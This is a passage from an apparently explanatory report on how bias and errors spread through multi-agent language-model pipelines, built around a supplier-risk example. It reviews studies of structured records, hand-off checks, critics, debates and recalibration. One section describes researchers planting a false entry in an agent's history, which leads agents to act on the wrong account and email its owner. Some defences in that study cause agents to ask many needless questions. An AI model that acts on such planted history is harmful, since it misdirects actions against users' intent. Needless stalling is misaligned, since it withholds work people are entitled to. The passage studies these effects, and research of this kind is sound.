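| J2 | The chance of a serious loss is 10% | – | Judgement | Plausible range 6 to 16% | F1, F2, F3 |
| Left out | 4 findings: 2 raise the risk, 2 lower it | – | Researcher's notes | – | – |

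The record contains no job titles, but it keeps the number of late deliveries and the possible excuse for them, both of which a summary might lose. The last column helps prevent the double counting that tripled the shift in the four-agent example by showing the reviewer that J1 adds nothing to F1. The last row makes a one-sided selection visible.

An empty field on a form can also stop an agent from guessing. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request in an accurate sentence that omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the booking agent sees that both fields are blank and asks for the missing details.

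But the record prevents double counting only if the reviewer follows it, and a language model may still treat J1 as new evidence. A program that adds up the evidence would be more reliable. The fields can also leave no place for a warning that fits none of them, so the company should include a space for free text.

### Do structured records help?

Cao and Dou (2026) ran the most direct test in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted and passed each through five agents, telling every agent to write a concise "verified" summary for the next. In one condition, agents received only the previous text. In the other, they received and returned a record of the claim, whether it had support, its source, the evidence and its history. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

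| After five agents | Text only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with the same meaning, one model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Claims with the same meaning, five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Share of output that was unsupported additions, one model | 31% | 2% |
| Share of output that was unsupported additions, five models | 59% | 3% |

These are large differences, but the record may have led agents to copy the claim instead of rewriting it. In the mixed chain, the first three agents' claims had a measured distance of zero from the original, so they were probably copied word for word. The packaging analyst can't copy its input, because its job is to turn notes into an assessment. Cao and Dou also didn't test the parts of the record separately, so the benefit may come mostly from having a field for the claim, rather than from the information about its source. At the fourth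 stage of the mixed chain, only 64.6 per cent of outputs kept all of that source information.

Preserving a claim more accurately doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *LDP* (2026), an agent combined the work of several others, sometimes with accurate information about how confident they were. Its decisions scored 7.65 with this information and 7.85 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

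There is also no good evidence that a fixed format makes a model less biased. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories changed models' decisions, and compared free text with JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs can read. The format made almost no difference, but the stories shifted decisions by less than 1 per cent in either format, so there was hardly any bias to remove.

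Fixed fields also cause practical problems. In the same test, every free-text answer contained a usable decision, but only 96.0 per cent of the JSON answers did. Small models do worse. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model produced faulty JSON 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The next agent received fragments of code mixed with reasoning, without the original question. One remedy is to let an agent reason in ordinary prose and fill in the fields afterwards. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that small models that first reasoned freely about a letter puzzle were about as accurate in JSON as in plain text, or more accurate.

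A record also preserves any bias in its entries. Suppose the analyst used to pass on half of any shift in the researcher's notes. If it now copies the entries faithfully, it passes on the whole shift.

### Removing names and ranks

An agent can't defer to rank if it doesn't know who reached a conclusion. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested a related idea with copies of the same model that answered exam questions and then read one another's answers. Since the copies were identical, an agent that disagreed with its peer should have switched to the peer's answer about as often as it kept its own. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the rate of switching was 0.608 higher than the rate of keeping. The difference fell to 0.024 after the researchers removed the labels showing which answer was the agent's own.

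Those labels distinguished only "self" from "peer", and the agents were debating, so the result may not apply to job titles in a chain. In the clinical experiment described earlier, the later agents' prompts praised the biased clinician, so deleting a title from the message would not have been enough, and the company would have to check the prompts too.

Anonymity hides useful information when rank reflects knowledge. If an engineer and a salesperson disagree about a printing machine, the reader would want to know who made which claim. The record above leaves out the rank of whoever reported each fact, but partly addresses this problem by naming the document behind the fact, which the reviewer can check.

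### Reading the source first

The analyst could read the supplier's documents and write down its own estimate before it sees the researcher's verdict. This should reduce deference and double counting, and the analyst can also find facts the researcher left out. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend hiding voting agents' answers from one another until each has given its own.

If the company saves the analyst's estimates from before and after reading the notes, it can see how much the notes changed the estimate. Suppose the analyst reaches 10 per cent by itself, then reads notes that imply 14.2 per cent and takes the midpoint in log-odds. Its final estimate is 11.9 per cent, which halves the shift in log-odds.

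Encouragingly, the shift faded at each hand-off in the Taiwanese recall experiment, where the agents had the official evidence. However, when people in the nuclear energy chains reread the original documents, their messages became more accurate but still ended up more negative than the first person's, since rereading can't remove a bias that the reader shares.

It also requires processing every document twice, and it fails if the researcher chose the documents. An analyst that receives six critical articles and no favourable ones will form its opinion from a biased selection. The list of documents therefore has to come from another source, such as a fixed checklist.

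### Checking between steps

Singh and Pawar compared a check at the end of their financial chain with checks at every hand-off. With no check, 60.7 per cent of the planted figures remained in the final report. A check at the end reduced this to 58.4 per cent, and checks at every hand-off reduced it to 16.2 per cent. The first hand-off was the best place to check, because the figures were still in their original form.

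Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a company's checks matters more than whether it checks at all. Their design can't establish that, because the end check could only detect errors, while the earlier checks sent corrections to the next agent. An end check that returned the report for correction might have done much better.

Reports had a lower average quality score with checks at every hand-off (3.93 on a 5-point scale) than with the end check (4.44). In about a third of the cases the hand-off checks caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not add the correct one, which left a gap. The evaluator scored only whether a report was internally consistent, so it gave no credit for correct figures. A larger obstacle for the packaging company is that these checks compared each figure with a known correct value, and no such value exists for how much a report should emphasise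 risk.

### Planting a wrong reference

In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested what happens when an agent doing office tasks commits to its first answer, and what happens when a second call checks that answer. In one task, the agent has to find the Northwind Global account, add a note, change the renewal date and email the account's owner. The system also contains a Northwind Labs account. After the first step, the instructions refer to the account only as "it" or "that account", so the agent has to remember which one it is working on.

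Without any interference, agents that started with the right item later switched to a wrong one in 18 per cent of eligible tasks. Locking the first choice in place stopped the switching completely.

The researchers then added a false entry to the agent's history, such as a claim that it had already identified the account as Northwind Labs. They did this in 160 tasks with each of eight models, 1,280 cases in all, and compared several defences.

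| Defence | Actions on the wrong item | Needless questions | Tasks with every action correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0% |
| Second call to the same model | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Second call to a small, cheap model | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |
| Check against the known answer | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8% |

The lock tripled the number of wrong actions overall. The factor ranged from 1.8 for Amazon's Nova Micro to 8.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, which went from 52 wrong actions to 442. Wrong actions rose most in tasks where one item led to another, from 61 to 1,011. With the wrong account locked in, the agent also emailed that account's owner.

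The second call to the small model cut wrong actions by 79 per cent. That model received only the original request and the list of possible items, so the false history could not affect its output. But the share of fully correct tasks fell slightly, because the agents asked many more unnecessary questions. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that asking may be reasonable when the history and the request conflict.

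The experiment's design partly determined the direction of the lock's effect, since the researchers had set the lock to the wrong item and the agents had instructions not to switch silently. The new information is the size of the effect and how much it varied between models.

The experiment examined wrong references within one agent's work and did not directly test how bias passes between agents. The two problems differ because a request that names Northwind Global has a right answer, while a supplier's documents may support several reasonable estimates. Still, a company that copies the researcher's first verdict into every later prompt creates something like a lock. An independent second estimate, made from the documents alone, would correspond to the verifying call.

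### Critics, debates and panels

Another option is to add an agent that only criticises. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), one agent wrote a response, a second checked it for unsupported assumptions and stereotypes, and a third rewrote it. In all three models tested, the gap between responses to Standard American English and African American English was smaller with this arrangement than with any other method.

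A vague request to improve a finished text may do harm. *Self-Debias* (2026) found that generic correction prompts made models perform much worse than no correction. The critic's position in the chain also matters. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, the reflecting agent usually narrowed the gap, but the next agent widened it again. In the packaging chain, the critic could look for claims without a source and for omitted facts that would change the estimate in either direction. Telling it to look for exaggerated risks would create a new prompt bias.

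In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion makes judgements more or less biased. Their agents compared two answers to the same question. The researchers then changed something that shouldn't matter and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one, claimed that most people preferred one, or asked the judge to reason about the task first.

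In the debates, a judge gave a verdict, a critic challenged it, and the judge could revise it over three rounds. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree. With ordinary models as critics, consistency fell after the first round for every pairing and every type of change, and recovered little in later rounds. The table shows the results for swapped answers on one of the two question sets.

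| Judge | Critic | Before the debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Unaffected by order | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.831 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Unaffected by order | 0.814 | 0.802 | 0.821 |

The critic in the third and fifth rows ran on a Qwen model altered so that answer order could not affect it. With this critic, Llama's consistency dipped slightly after the first round and GPT-4o-mini's rose, then both improved with each further round. Some of the improvement may come from using a different model, because an ordinary Llama critic also brought GPT-4o-mini back to 0.765 after three rounds.

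Ma and colleagues also tried a meta-judge, an agent that reads several independent verdicts and either picks one or writes its own. Its consistency was usually within 2 per cent of a single judge's. With verdicts from four models, it sometimes did better on swapped answers. GPT-4o-mini's score, for example, rose from 0.793 to 0.854 on the second question set. Adding the altered Qwen model to the panel made little difference, because the meta-judge did not favour that model's verdicts.

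They interpret the fall in consistency during debates as growing bias, but it could also be growing randomness. A critic that encourages the judge to reconsider may make the verdict less stable even when the answers haven't changed. Their consistency score doesn't subtract how often two runs of the same prompt disagree, so it can't distinguish bias from randomness.

The results suggest that the packaging company would do better with several independent assessments than with an argument between agents. Each extra assessment requires another call, and the extra assessments can't help if they all rely on the same biased notes. Mixing models may help with errors specific to one model, but agents from several developers still spent days looking for the invented contact list.

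### Using fewer steps

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* found losses at hand-offs, which is a reason to use fewer hand-offs. Long chains are also slow. The pipeline of small models in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* took an average of 920 seconds per programming problem, or about 42 hours for the whole set of 164.

Shortening a chain can reduce the final bias if every prompt adds to it, but can increase it if only the first prompt does. Suppose each agent passes on 90% of the shift it receives. If every prompt adds 2 points, cutting the chain from five agents to three reduces the final shift from 8.2 points to 5.4. If only the first prompt adds 2 points, the same cut raises the final shift from 1.3 points to 1.6, because fewer agents weaken the bias after it enters. A shorter chain may also lose an agent that was correcting mistakes.

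Narrowing each agent's task also limits what the agent can add. Splitting a task among more agents creates more hand-offs, but the company can avoid this by narrowing a task without splitting it. For example, the writer could copy and explain the approved estimate instead of making a new one.

### Correcting the final estimate

If the company can't find or remove the cause, it can adjust the result. With enough past outcomes, it can recalibrate the chain by fitting a line such as

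corrected log-odds = α + β × estimated log-odds

Here α corrects estimates that are consistently too high or too low, and β corrects estimates that are too extreme or too moderate. To fit the line, the company would need hundreds of outcomes, and it has none for suppliers it rejected. It would also have to refit the line whenever somebody edited a prompt.

A separate statistical model, trained on past suppliers, can also provide a check on the agents' verdict. In the student experiment, such a model greatly reduced the effect of one biased agent but helped much less when all the agents were biased. Wu and colleagues describe arbitration as effective only within limits. The model also uses only the variables it was trained on, so if no past supplier depended on a single printing machine, it can't account for that risk.

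### Overcorrection

Subtracting the average shift works only if the shift is about the same in every case. Suppose the sentence adds 1.2 to the log-odds for half the suppliers, those with long files full of minor complaints, and adds nothing for the rest. The average shift is 0.6, so the company subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds of every estimate. The company's limit is 20 per cent.

| Supplier | True risk | Shift | Estimate before correction | Estimate after correction |
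|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long file | 15% | 1.2 | 36.9% | 24.3% |
| Short file | 30% | 0 | 30.0% | 19.0% |

Before the correction, the company wrongly rejected the first supplier and rightly rejected the second. It still rejects the first but now accepts the second, which is twice as risky. The average bias is zero, but the company now makes two wrong decisions instead of one.

The recalibration line can't fix this either, because it keeps suppliers in the same order as long as β is positive, and the chain has put the safer supplier above the riskier one. The company would have to correct the two groups separately or find out why long files affect the researcher more.

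*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found a similar limit when working inside the model itself. It identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with a bias, then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. This reduced the bias modestly but also led to somewhat fewer correct answers. Subtracting a pattern learned from one bias had some effect on others but always worked best on the bias it was learned from.

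Counter-instructions can overcorrect in the same way. Suppose the company tells the analyst, "The researcher exaggerates risks, so discount its warnings." This may bring the estimate for an ordinary supplier with tilted notes back to 10 per cent. But another supplier may have six adverse facts in its notes because it really is riskier, and the analyst will discount those warnings too, even though a proper reading would give 14.2 per cent. If somebody later deletes the original sentence from the researcher's prompt but forgets to remove the counter-instruction from the analyst's, the chain will understate the risk of every supplier.
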